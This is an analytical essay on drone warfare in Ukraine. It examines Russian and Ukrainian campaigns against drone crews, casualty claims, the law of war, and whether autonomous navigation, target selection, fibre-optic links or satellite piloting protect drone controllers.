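Brovdi took over Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in June 2025 and immediately made Russian drone crews his main target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia’s drone nests* attributes the choice to Russia's shift to fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian jammers could not stop these drones, so stopping their crews became easier. The same reasoning applies to drones that need no control link. Making drones immune to jamming may protect the controller from direction finding, but it also gives the enemy a stronger reason to hunt for whoever launches them.

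Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes, which they can exchange for equipment. Brovdi set out the rates for drone pilots in Censor.NET's *Eliminating enemy drone pilots to become priority for Unmanned Systems Forces*. Wounding a Russian pilot earned 15 points and killing one earned 25, which he equated to six tanks. A unit could exchange those 25 points for 19 standard FPV drones or five with thermal cameras.

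These rates are incentives and a poor guide to the cost of replacing a pilot or a tank. Officials change them as the fighting changes. By 2026 Russia had pulled much of its equipment out of easy reach and was attacking with small groups of infantry, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and the points for killing soldiers had risen. A drone operator was still worth twice as many points as an infantryman, under a defence ministry rule reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. Reconnaissance units also earn points for finding a drone crew at any distance from the front, and Ukraine is forming special units to hunt these crews.

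Russian military bloggers gave their own side conflicting advice when Brovdi's campaign began. One advised crews to improve their camouflage and change positions more often, and reported that Ukraine was willing to use HIMARS, an American-made rocket launcher, against a drone position it had located. Another warned that movement attracts surveillance, and recommended false antennas and separate shelters for operators and engineers.

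Ukraine has since taken the campaign well behind the front. In October 2026 General Andrii Biletskyi said that his corps had used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found, and that Rubicon's morale had fallen sharply (Zoria, 2026, *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*). The next month Ukraine announced that it had struck four Russian drone control posts in one day, including one in Russia's Bryansk region, and was still assessing Russian losses (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). Burdeinaya (2026), in *Охота на охотников* ("Hunting the hunters"), describes an attack on a base for Rubicon operators in occupied Berdiansk, 107 kilometres from the front. All three accounts rest on Ukrainian military statements, but if the last is accurate, Ukraine can strike drone operators more than 100 kilometres from the front.

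### Attacks on crews and attacks on roads

Much of Rubicon's success came from attacking trucks, though it is known for hunting drone pilots. In Kursk, the loss of the supply roads made the Ukrainian position untenable. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) compares the attacks on Ukraine's near rear to the work air forces used to do with bombers. In early 2026, Ukrainian sources cited by the institute reported that Russian forces near Kostiantynivka were prioritizing attacks on supply routes over combat operations, patrolling the roads from the air and leaving drones beside them in ambush. The same sources listed hunting drone operators as an additional task.

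Attacks on supply routes can have the same results as attacks on drone crews. Brigades near Kostiantynivka told the Foreign Policy Research Institute that some Russian advances came after the brigades could no longer supply their infantry or drone positions. A crew without batteries and explosives stops flying even if nobody has attacked it. Crews also travel on the supply roads, so some members may die in trucks targeted for their cargo.

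However, this difference matters a lot for the argument about autonomy, because a drone that picks its own target does not protect the driver who delivers it. Attacks on roads are a reason to use more ground robots and put up nets, whether a person or software chooses the drone's target. Rubicon also hits antennas and Starlink satellite terminals, which can leave a crew alive but unable to fly. Either a drone that needs no link or a spare terminal would get around that problem.

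RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*, published in September 2025, gives rough figures for Rubicon's targets, citing LostArmour, a pro-Kremlin site that catalogues strikes. More than 25 percent of Rubicon's recorded strikes were on drones, and another 15 percent were on radar, communications and jamming equipment. So even the unit best known for hunting crews spends much of its effort on the drones themselves. Drones in the air are much easier to find than crews, though a crew may be worth far more.

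### How many crews have died

The circulating claim that a Ukrainian brigade lost 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week seems to come from the same RFE/RL article. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who works at the Foreign Policy Research Institute and often visits the front, told RFE/RL that in one location a brigade had reported losing "up to" 70 percent in a week to Rubicon. The figure is therefore a secondhand account of a report by an unnamed brigade.

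Later versions of the claim left out details. On 18 September 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Leader of Russia's most elite drone unit identified* gave the figure as 70 percent, without "up to", and did not name Lee. The Cipher Brief restored the "up to" in 2026 but named no source, and used the figure to help argue that danger and manpower shortages are pushing Ukraine toward autonomous weapons. It also reports that another brigade lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. This closely matches what a battalion commander in the 93rd Brigade told CNN about a week in Kostiantynivka. If that is the source, a battalion's losses have been attributed to a whole brigade, and in any case the commander was describing equipment losses, not casualties.

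Lee's report may well be true, since he has good contacts and units under attack by Rubicon have every reason to tell him about their losses. But it omits nearly all the details needed to interpret it. He does not name the brigade or the week, or say how many operators the brigade had to begin with. It is also unclear whether "losing" refers only to deaths or includes the wounded and those who had to abandon their positions, and whether "operators" means the controllers alone or the whole crew.

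It was also probably an extreme week. RFE/RL dates Rubicon's systematic attacks on operators to February 2025, about 30 weeks before the article. If Rubicon faced only ten brigades in that time, there were 300 brigade-weeks in which heavy losses could have occurred, and people repeat the worst case. Losses at that rate could not have been normal, because a brigade that lost 70 percent of its operators every week would have 9 percent left after two weeks and under 3 percent after three, unless it could replace them almost at once. Yet Ukrainian drones remained the main danger to Russian infantry.

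Lee told ChinaTalk, in a discussion of how many casualties drones cause, that people should question statistics without a clear source because such statistics shape views of modern war. He put the casualty question to more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, and reported the range of answers. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of losses among drone crews.

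The lowest figures are no more reliable. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2025) asserted in March 2025 that very few drone operators had died, because they worked from safe places, but this was before Rubicon's teams moved from Kursk to Donetsk. DroneXL (2026) gives a cumulative casualty rate of 1 percent for Brovdi's unit, apparently from his own count. The unit is one of the best-equipped drone units in Ukraine, and the rate depends on whether he counts everyone in it or only those who go near the front. Rates of 1 percent over years in one unit and 70 percent over a week in another could both be correct.

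The Kyiv Independent counted 31 strikes in videos Rubicon published in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. It could not verify them all. The counts don't establish whether Rubicon gives priority to drone crews, because they include strikes on vehicles and on drones in flight. They would also have risen because Rubicon grew and had more crews with cameras.

Neither army publishes its dead and wounded by role or the number of people serving in each role, so outsiders cannot tell whether flying drones is more dangerous than serving in the infantry. Suppose a brigade has 100 drone operators and 1,000 infantry, and in a month loses five operators and 100 infantry. The infantry are in twice as much danger, but the five operators may be harder to replace. An army that mainly wanted to save lives would start by getting its infantry out of the trenches, while one short of trained people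 might start by protecting its operators.

Better data probably exist. Ukraine's points system requires confirmation of each strike, so its defence ministry presumably has a tally of the Russian operators its units say they have hit. That tally would be biased too, because a video of an exploding dugout rarely shows who was inside, and double points give units a reason to assume it was a drone crew.

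The evidence for the second premise is therefore stronger on what armies want than on what they achieve. Ukraine pays extra for killing drone operators, and Russia has built a large organisation to hunt them, which shows that both consider a crew more valuable than its drone. It is still unknown how much danger an ordinary operator faces, or how strong the pressure is to build drones that don't need one.

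### The legal position

The law of war allows both armies to target drone crews. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, treats all members of the armed forces except medics and chaplains as combatants. The enemy may attack combatants at any time, whether they are flying a drone or asleep. A soldier who controls drones from an office in Kyiv is as lawful a target as one in a trench, though an attack on an office in a neutral country would raise separate questions. Soldiers become protected from attack if they surrender or if wounds leave them unable to fight.

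Moving drone controllers from dugouts to cities makes them safer, partly because it puts civilians near them, but it also endangers those civilians. An enemy who wants to hit a controller in a block of flats has to take feasible precautions to spare the residents, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The controller's own side has a duty, as far as feasible, to keep military targets out of densely populated areas.

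Civilians who fly combat missions lose their protection from attack while they do so. The treaty shields civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and piloting an attack drone clearly counts as direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on that phrase lists unmanned aircraft among the means of taking a direct part from far away. Under that guidance, a civilian who flies one mission and goes home regains protection, but one who flies continuously for an armed group does not. The United States takes a harsher view of civilians who repeatedly join and leave the fighting. Civilians who fly combat missions also lack a soldier's legal right to fight, so a state that captures them can prosecute them merely for taking part. A volunteer who only assembles drones in a workshop generally keeps personal protection under the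 Red Cross guidance, although the workshop may be a lawful target.

None of this excuses attacks on civilians living near the front. *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (Kulish, 2026) reports that FPV drones have hit buses, cars and buildings in Kharkiv. A Ukrainian air-defence officer there links the latest surge in attacks to Rubicon's arrival and describes it as a kind of exam in which crews hunt civilians. That is one officer's allegation, but deliberate attacks on civilians would be war crimes whoever flew the drones.

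Automating every decision in a drone attack would not make an army's remaining drone crew any less lawful to kill. A soldier who supervises an autonomous drone and can call off its attack has the same legal status as one who flies it by hand or one who launches it and walks away. A civilian supervising a particular attack would very probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, while a programmer who wrote the software a year earlier very probably would not.

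## What each degree of autonomy does for the controller's safety

The law of war gives drone crews no protection from attack, so automation can make them safer only by making them harder to find or reach. Whether it does depends heavily on which job the software takes over. The most widespread kind of automation leaves a short-range controller nearly as exposed as before, so the argument's third premise, that automation makes controllers safer, does not always hold.

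The table applies the main functions to a ten-kilometre flight at 60 kilometres an hour. The launch crew are the soldiers who carry, arm and launch the drone.

| Who does what | How long the controller transmits | Who has to be near the front |
|---|---|---|
| A person flies the drone by video | 10 minutes | Controller, navigator, launch crew |
| A person flies, and terminal guidance takes over 1 km from the target | 9 minutes | Controller, navigator, launch crew |
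| Software navigates, and a person approves the target from a picture | About a second | Launch crew, plus the controller if the link is short-range radio |
| Software navigates to a fixed target that a person chose before launch | Not at all | Launch crew |
| Software navigates and selects the target | Not at all | Launch crew |
| Several drones coordinate with each other | Depends on who selects the targets | Launch crew, with more drones to prepare |

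A controller who chooses a fixed target before launch sends no more radio signals than one who lets the drone choose. Autonomous target selection can therefore make the controller safer only when the target may move or its exact location is unknown.

### Navigation without satellites

Unlike the FPV drones that Jajcay's team flew by video, larger drones usually follow satellite signals, which both armies jam.

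Navigation software uses a camera instead. In *visual odometry*, the onboard computer measures how ground features shift between frames and adds up the shifts to estimate how far the drone has flown. Small errors accumulate, so on long flights the computer also compares the view with stored satellite images to correct its position estimate.

Ukraine's long-range attack drones have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. According to CSIS, their routes usually include more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. In early 2025, a person still did most of the steering during the final approach of the Lyutyi, one of the most successful models.

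In a 2024 trial, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, from about 40 kilometres behind the front, well out of range of ordinary FPV drones. It flew another 95 kilometres, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a successful rocket strike, in which software did not choose the target.

Autonomous navigation does more than any other function to reduce a controller's radio transmissions, because nobody has to send commands during the flight. If the target is a bridge or a building, a person can choose it before launch and never transmit. Cruise missiles have worked in roughly this way for decades. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes how the Tomahawk compares the ground below with stored images on its way to a preprogrammed target.

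### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes over much later in the flight. CSIS describes the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The controller enters a PIN, flies the drone to the area by video and looks for a target. Once the controller locks onto one, the software steers the dive. If the link still works, the controller can adjust the aim, for example toward the thinnest part of a tank's armour. The system also has a cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it passes through jamming on the way.

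Systems differ in how much they recognise. A $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses a neural network to keep redrawing the outline of a moving target. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving patch of high contrast without classifying it as a tank, a truck or anything else, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who also wrote the earlier CSIS study, describes this simpler method as a practical response to jamming.

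Portable jammers typically protect an area within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour crosses the last 300 metres in 18 seconds, and a controller who locked on from a kilometre away has already finished their work by then. The software also compensates for delays in the video, which can reach two or three seconds. In that time, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres from where the controller sees it.

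Neither advantage hides the controller, who still has to fly nine of the ten kilometres by hand and find the target on the screen. An analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* noted that Russian homing drones, too, still needed an operator to determine the target. At best, the controller can switch off the transmitter at lock-on and start packing up a minute earlier.

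Controllers of longer-range drones gain more. Drone links need a roughly clear line between antenna and drone, so the curve of the earth limits their range. Over smooth ground the limit in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the drone in metres. With an antenna five metres up, a controller can reach a drone at 300 metres from about 80 kilometres away, but once the drone drops to two metres, the limit is about 15 kilometres. If software handles the dive, the controller can sit much farther back, provided the transmitter is strong enough. The Fourth Law expected guidance for fixed-wing drones to extend their operating distance by 48 to 96 kilometres. Controllers of FPV quadcopters benefit less, because somebody has to launch the drones close to the front anyway.

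### How often guided drones hit

The available hit rates come from soldiers and manufacturers, and none comes from a controlled trial.

| Drones | Hit rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Most cheap FPV missions, flown by hand | 10–15% | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots, flying by hand | 30–50% | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| One team's sorties in 2024 and 2025 | 43% | Jajcay's own count |
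| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Military and company sources interviewed by CSIS |

CSIS counts guidance of the final approach as part of "autonomous navigation", so the last figure doesn't show what terminal guidance achieves by itself. Several sources from different organisations agreed on the figure, but companies that sell such systems benefit from a high number. A drone counts as hitting its target if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, which may leave a tank damaged but repairable.

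The software helps weak pilots most. CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times, but it is only 1.4 to 2.7 times compared with a highly skilled pilot.

Jajcay's count is a rough check on the CSIS range. Jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. If terminal guidance had saved all of those and changed nothing else, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent. Some jamming starts long before a controller can lock on, so the real gain would have been smaller. Still, 70 percent or more is believable for a good team, and most of the gain could come from defeating jammers.

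Both armies have bought the technology in quantity. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of that year's total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Bondar also found that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone had basic AI functions, and cited reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025.

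Claims about particular attacks deserve more caution. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, reported that a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone. This appeared to be a success for its improved software, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

More accurate drones could still protect controllers indirectly. CSIS found that units with autonomous navigation often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each flight lasted ten minutes, a controller flying by hand would transmit for 80 or 90 minutes per target, compared with 9 to 18 minutes if terminal guidance handled the last kilometre. CSIS expects quicker success to give the enemy fewer chances to find the crew and strike back.

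That benefit may not last, because a commander can give a more accurate crew more targets. If the crew flies as many drones a day as before, it transmits for nearly as long, and the enemy has more reason to hunt it.

### Autonomous target selection

With autonomous target selection, the controller doesn't have to transmit even when the target moves. Developers train a neural network on pictures to find objects such as trucks in camera images. The network gives each object it detects a category and a confidence score, and the drone attacks if the score passes a threshold set before launch. The War Zone points out that an army fighting for high stakes might set the threshold low to get more attacks, while one under more pressure to spare civilians might set it high.

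The best-documented example before 2026 is Russia's V2U, a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available object-detection network. According to Bondar, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no communication equipment. She concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

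Removing the modem left the Ukrainians nothing to jam. It probably did much less to protect the Russian controllers, since controllers who connect through a phone network don't need a transmitter near the front.

A controller who hunts trucks by short-range radio would gain far more, because the enemy would have no link to trace. But most of that gain comes from no longer flying the drone by hand. If the drone already navigates by itself, letting it also select the target removes only the one-second approval and the need to be within reach of a working link.

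### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone had an Nvidia minicomputer, which the company does not sell in Russia but resellers do offer. Most public information about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* summarises.

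According to the Ukrainian investigators, Russian operators sent the drone, one of about six, toward a particular petrol station. Near the station its software selected a final target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a block of flats, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died.

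The hardware is the strongest evidence. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers and no radio antennas. The Jetson Orin is a civilian module for robots and costs a few hundred dollars, possibly more than a basic Molniya, which started at about $300. Nvidia identified it from photographs, according to The Insider. However, Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones.

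Ukrainian officials also say that none of the six drones was transmitting and that the computer was unencrypted. They found terrain images on it that the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Only the officials' description of that code is public.

What the software did on this flight has to be inferred. A drone without an antenna may be flying to preset coordinates. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but matching terrain images also takes computing power, so the computer alone doesn't prove that the drone selected targets. The code is much better evidence because it includes a list of things to attack, which navigation doesn't require. But the code only shows what the software could recognise, and the drone hit a wall before reaching whatever it had selected. The officials' best guess,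 based on the code and the destination, is that it was targeting the propane tanks. Their account of the system is probably right, but their account of its last seconds is less certain.

A person had chosen the petrol station, so it is debatable whether the strike was under human control. The drone's final choice added very little to the controller's safety. Because petrol stations do not move, the Russians could have programmed the position of the station's tanks before launch, and nobody would have had to transmit then either.

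### Tests by both armies

The Zaporizhzhia strike was one of a series of Russian tests. According to DroneXL, Russia began flying AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026, after several months of trials with the V2U. On some V2U flights, a person still chose the target and the software handled only the last stretch. Ukrainian interceptor drones first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, near Zaporizhzhia (sUAS News, *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time*, 2026). On 3 July, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, described their widespread use over the city and warned that conventional drone detectors might miss them. Detectors that rely on radio signals have nothing to pick up, so radio silence protects the drone as well as its controller.

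Local air-defence officials said the tests concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they didn't know why. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are trying to find and fix the system's mistakes. Stationary targets would suit that purpose, since a tester knows beforehand what is there. The acting mayor counted 54 Russian drone strikes on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, but her count doesn't show how many of the drones were autonomous.

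Fedorov said after leaving the defence ministry that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from attacks by these drones.

An earlier Ukrainian test became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that a military unit sent out ten self-targeting quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. It adds that Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially fields no system that can select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Kokhanovskyy's account in dev.ua, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", searching for targets on their own. They had no control link and sent back no video. He told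 reporters that they hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck", though Glavnoe.in.ua notes that he was not at the test and that the developers never introduced the system more widely.

The unit learned the result by sending piloted drones to look, so a completely silent attack was still followed by somebody flying a drone over the same ground by remote control. An army that wants to know what its autonomous drones have hit will often need a camera and a link afterwards, although its operators can choose a safer moment to use them.

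Fully autonomous attacks remain a small part of the war, but the change has been quick. In early 2025, Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. By September 2026, McAuliffe thought hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within a few years.

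### Coordination among drones

Drones that coordinate can search an area together, avoid attacking the same truck twice and adjust when one of them is lost. If they coordinate by radio, an enemy can trace the signals to locate the drones, but not the controller. If a person approves each target, however, the controller still has to transmit.

The V2U may coordinate without radio. Bondar describes groups of six or seven flying at staggered heights, with distinctive wing markings that the others' cameras could recognise. If air defences hit one, the rest scatter and regroup. She stresses that the role of the markings is inferred from images and cannot be confirmed. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked.

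Much of the other evidence consists of plans. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that anyone had used them in combat. In 2025, the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reported that hardware limits were holding back autonomous Ukrainian swarms and predicted that full autonomy would probably stay out of reach. That prediction looks too pessimistic for single drones hunting a few kinds of objects, but more reasonable for large groups.

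Coordination mainly reduces the number of controllers, for instance by letting one pilot direct several drones. It doesn't make the soldiers who launch the drones any safer. They may even spend more time in the open, because seven drones take longer to unload and arm than one.

### The soldiers who launch the drones

People brought every drone in these examples to its launch site, and the drone's range mostly determines how close to the enemy that site must be. The quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's account flew three to five kilometres, so their launch crew was at most five kilometres from the soldiers they attacked, regardless of what the software could do. To reach Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres beyond the front, the crew of a Molniya-1, which flies 30 to 40 kilometres, can launch from no more than 16 to 26 kilometres behind their own lines. With the Molniya-2, which flies up to 80 kilometres,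 the crew can be up to 66 kilometres back.

Autonomy helps indirectly here. A longer-range drone is useful against moving targets only if it can find them when it arrives, and a short-range radio link may not reach that far. But satellite links also solve this problem, and the reconnaissance version of the Molniya-2 reportedly uses Starlink.

The time that people spend near the front matters too. Suppose four people occupy a launch position for 24 hours, for a total of 96 person-hours in danger. If software replaces the controller and the navigator, but the other two stay to launch drones on request, the total falls to 48 person-hours. If those two instead drive up, launch a batch within an hour and leave, it falls to two. The danger would fall by much less than the hours, because they would spend that time in the open or on supply roads that enemy drones patrol. They could also leave just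 as early if a controller in a distant city approved the targets.

Developers are also trying to automate the launch. Automatic takeoff and landing is the last of five steps in The Fourth Law's plan, as CSIS describes it. One proposed use is sentry drones that wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and take off by themselves to meet an attack. Soldiers could then be under cover when the drones launch, but would still have to set out the drones, change their batteries and repair them.

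Ground robots could do some of the carrying. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of the machines remotely, so the operation kept soldiers out of the assault but still needed controllers.

An enemy can still hunt a launch crew by sight when no controller is transmitting, though no public figures separate deaths among launch crews from deaths among controllers. Distance doesn't guarantee safety either. If Ukraine's account is accurate, its attack in Berdiansk reached drone operators 107 kilometres behind the front. A Molniya-2 crew would have to be about 40 kilometres closer to the front than that to hit Zaporizhzhia.

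## Protecting controllers while keeping the decision human

The soldiers who launch a drone have to be within its range of the target whether or not its software chooses what to hit. The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on whether an army can protect its controllers about as well as autonomous weapons would, at a price it will pay, while they still choose the targets. Ukraine has tried several ways of doing this. They work best for its larger, longer-range drones and much less well for the small ones used for most of the fighting.

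### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of bare glass fibre that carries commands to the drone and video back. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, that the enemy therefore has no radio signal to detect or jam. The spool weighs more than a kilogram and makes the drone slower and harder to fly, but the controller keeps a steady picture even when the drone is just above the ground, in a trench or inside a building. A controller who notices a stretcher in the last seconds can still turn the drone away, which is impossible once a drone on terminal guidance has lost its link.

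A fibre-optic link protects the controller less than its lack of a radio signal suggests. Kostiuk and colleagues find that so many drones now watch the front that visual and thermal observation has overtaken radio detection. Most Ukrainian crews fly their fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). A crew with 20 kilometres of cable and a target five kilometres behind the Russian front can be at most 15 kilometres behind its own front, which is within reach of Russian FPV drones.

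Longer fibre-optic cables could let drone crews work farther from the front. Militarnyi's *Ptashka Drones Achieves 50 km Range with Successful Fiber Optic Drone Use* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer released footage in December 2025 of strikes with a 50-kilometre spool. With that spool, a crew attacking a target 5 kilometres beyond the front could sit up to 45 kilometres behind the front. But commanders may prefer to leave crews where they are and hit targets farther away, and Russian crews also have 50-kilometre spools.

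The cable can also lead the enemy to the crew. Ukrainian soldiers used to spot Russian fibres glinting in the sun and follow them back to the operators. Trench Art reports that this rarely works now on the busiest battlefields because so many old fibres cover the ground, although burning them off would make new ones stand out. The other countermeasures in a US Army article, *Fiber Optic Drones*, also require physical access to the cable and have had little success.

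Whether fibre-optic drones are affordable depends on how many a crew needs for each hit. Jajcay found that ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled a drone's price, so fibre saves money if it cuts the number of drones per hit by more than half. An officer in the Ukrainian drone unit Lasar's Group, call sign Phoenix, says in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026) that a drone with homing software may hit on the third or fourth attempt, while a fibre-optic one is guaranteed to hit on the first. That guarantee is hard to believe because other crews complain of faulty spools. But even if a crew used three fibre-optic drones for every two hits, each hit would cost about as much as three radio drones.

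His unit has switched all its FPV drones to fibre-optic cable and uses none with homing software. Both methods counter jamming, but fibre leaves the controller in charge until impact.

Supply problems could reverse that choice. Phoenix says that demand for fibre is dozens of times what Chinese factories can produce, and that Russia buys it up in advance. According to the news report *‘They cannot be jammed’*, drones that were almost certainly Ukrainian hit a plant in Saransk that a Russian Telegram channel called the country's only maker of optical fibre. Poor quality can also endanger crews. One Ukrainian crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

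Fibre is nonetheless the most widely used of these alternatives. Ukraine's armed forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the defence ministry's procurement agency in 2025, and in 2026 they had received more than 92 percent of that number by April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about a million. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) puts the industry's capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year, so fibre-optic drones would make up about an eighth of that capacity and a larger share of the drones the state can afford to buy.

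The share of drones that are fibre-optic varies widely between units. In January 2026 a Ukrainian officer estimated that it was no more than 15 percent along the front as a whole, but in the National Guard it had reached 70 percent by September. A Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region said on national television that 90 percent of the Russian drones attacking his area were fibre-optic (Gwara Media, 2026).

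### Distant antennas and relay drones

A crew that flies by radio can put its antenna on a mast away from its shelter and connect the two by cable. Ukrainian crews were doing this by autumn 2022, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Two good bearings can locate the mast to within an area of about 12 hectares, but if the crew could be anywhere within a kilometre of the mast, the enemy has to search 314 hectares, about 26 times as much.

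The real gain is smaller, because few places in that circle offer good cover and the cable leads to the one the crew is using. The enemy can also destroy the mast, which stops the flying until somebody goes out to replace it. Still, the method is cheap, and it doesn't change what the controller sees or decides. Neither army publishes figures on how many crews use it.

Relay drones extend the range by flying high and passing the controller's signal on to the attack drone. Farrell reports that the 422nd Regiment, the Ukrainian unit that flies the Zozulia, pairs two of its smaller attack drones with reconnaissance aircraft that find targets and repeat the signal. Over smooth ground, an antenna five metres up can stay in contact with a drone two metres above the ground out to about 15 kilometres. A relay at 1,000 metres can do so out to about 135 kilometres, if the transmitters are strong enough.

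The controller still transmits, but a relay can stay over friendly territory, so a narrow beam aimed at it need not point toward the enemy. The relay is easier to find, and an interceptor that shoots it down cuts off every drone that depends on it. Some crews also use larger "mothership" drones to carry FPV drones part of the way. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* that these motherships are becoming more common.

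### Flying from another city

Satellite internet lets controllers work from much farther away. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, presents this as Ukraine's first response to Rubicon and acknowledges that full autonomy may be years away.

Soldiers in southern Ukraine launch the Zozulia, a car-sized drone, and a distant controller then flies it over satellite internet. The launch crew assembles the drone in minutes by the red light of their headlamps. They test its petrol engine, arm the warhead, calibrate the navigation and lift the drone onto a catapult, then shelter in a dugout while it launches. One of the crew, call sign Honey Badger, spent years flying smaller drones much closer to the front and told Farrell that the work is a lot easier at a distance.

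The Zozulia belongs to a class Ukrainians call "middle strike", for targets about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front. The regiment also flies the American-built Hornet, which costs around $5,000 and carries a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Hornets have attacked fuel tankers and supply trucks in large numbers. Because trucks move, a drone without a link would have to pick them out by itself, but live video lets a person in Kyiv do it.

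Another Ukrainian unit, Orion, adopted long-distance piloting expressly because Russia had made drone pilots its main target. *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*, a Censor.NET article, describes a supply mission that an operator in western Ukraine flew from more than 1,100 kilometres away. The Vampire is a heavy drone with six propellers. Pilots learn to fly it in five days, while earlier drones with such links took a month to learn and cost nearly five times as much. An Orion officer calls the protection "effectively 100%", which is too strong because Russian missiles and long-range drones can reach every part of Ukraine. A controller in Lviv no longer has to fear artillery, FPV drones or being located by an antenna's signal, but the soldiers who load and launch the Vampire still face those dangers.

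Long-distance piloting has been slower to reach small drones. In April 2026 the Financial Times' *Ukraine's drone pilots hit Russian targets from 500km away* reported that nobody had yet deployed it for the small quadcopters that soldiers fly from a few kilometres away. By August the 425th Assault Regiment had a system for FPV drones, which five soldiers built in about two months from a reprogrammed Wi-Fi router and a Starlink connection. The developers wanted to pull operators back from the front and found the commercial systems too expensive. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports more than 100 successful combat flights, including deliveries, which is very few in a war that consumes millions of drones. But the parts are cheap, and the site reports that other units have begun using the system.

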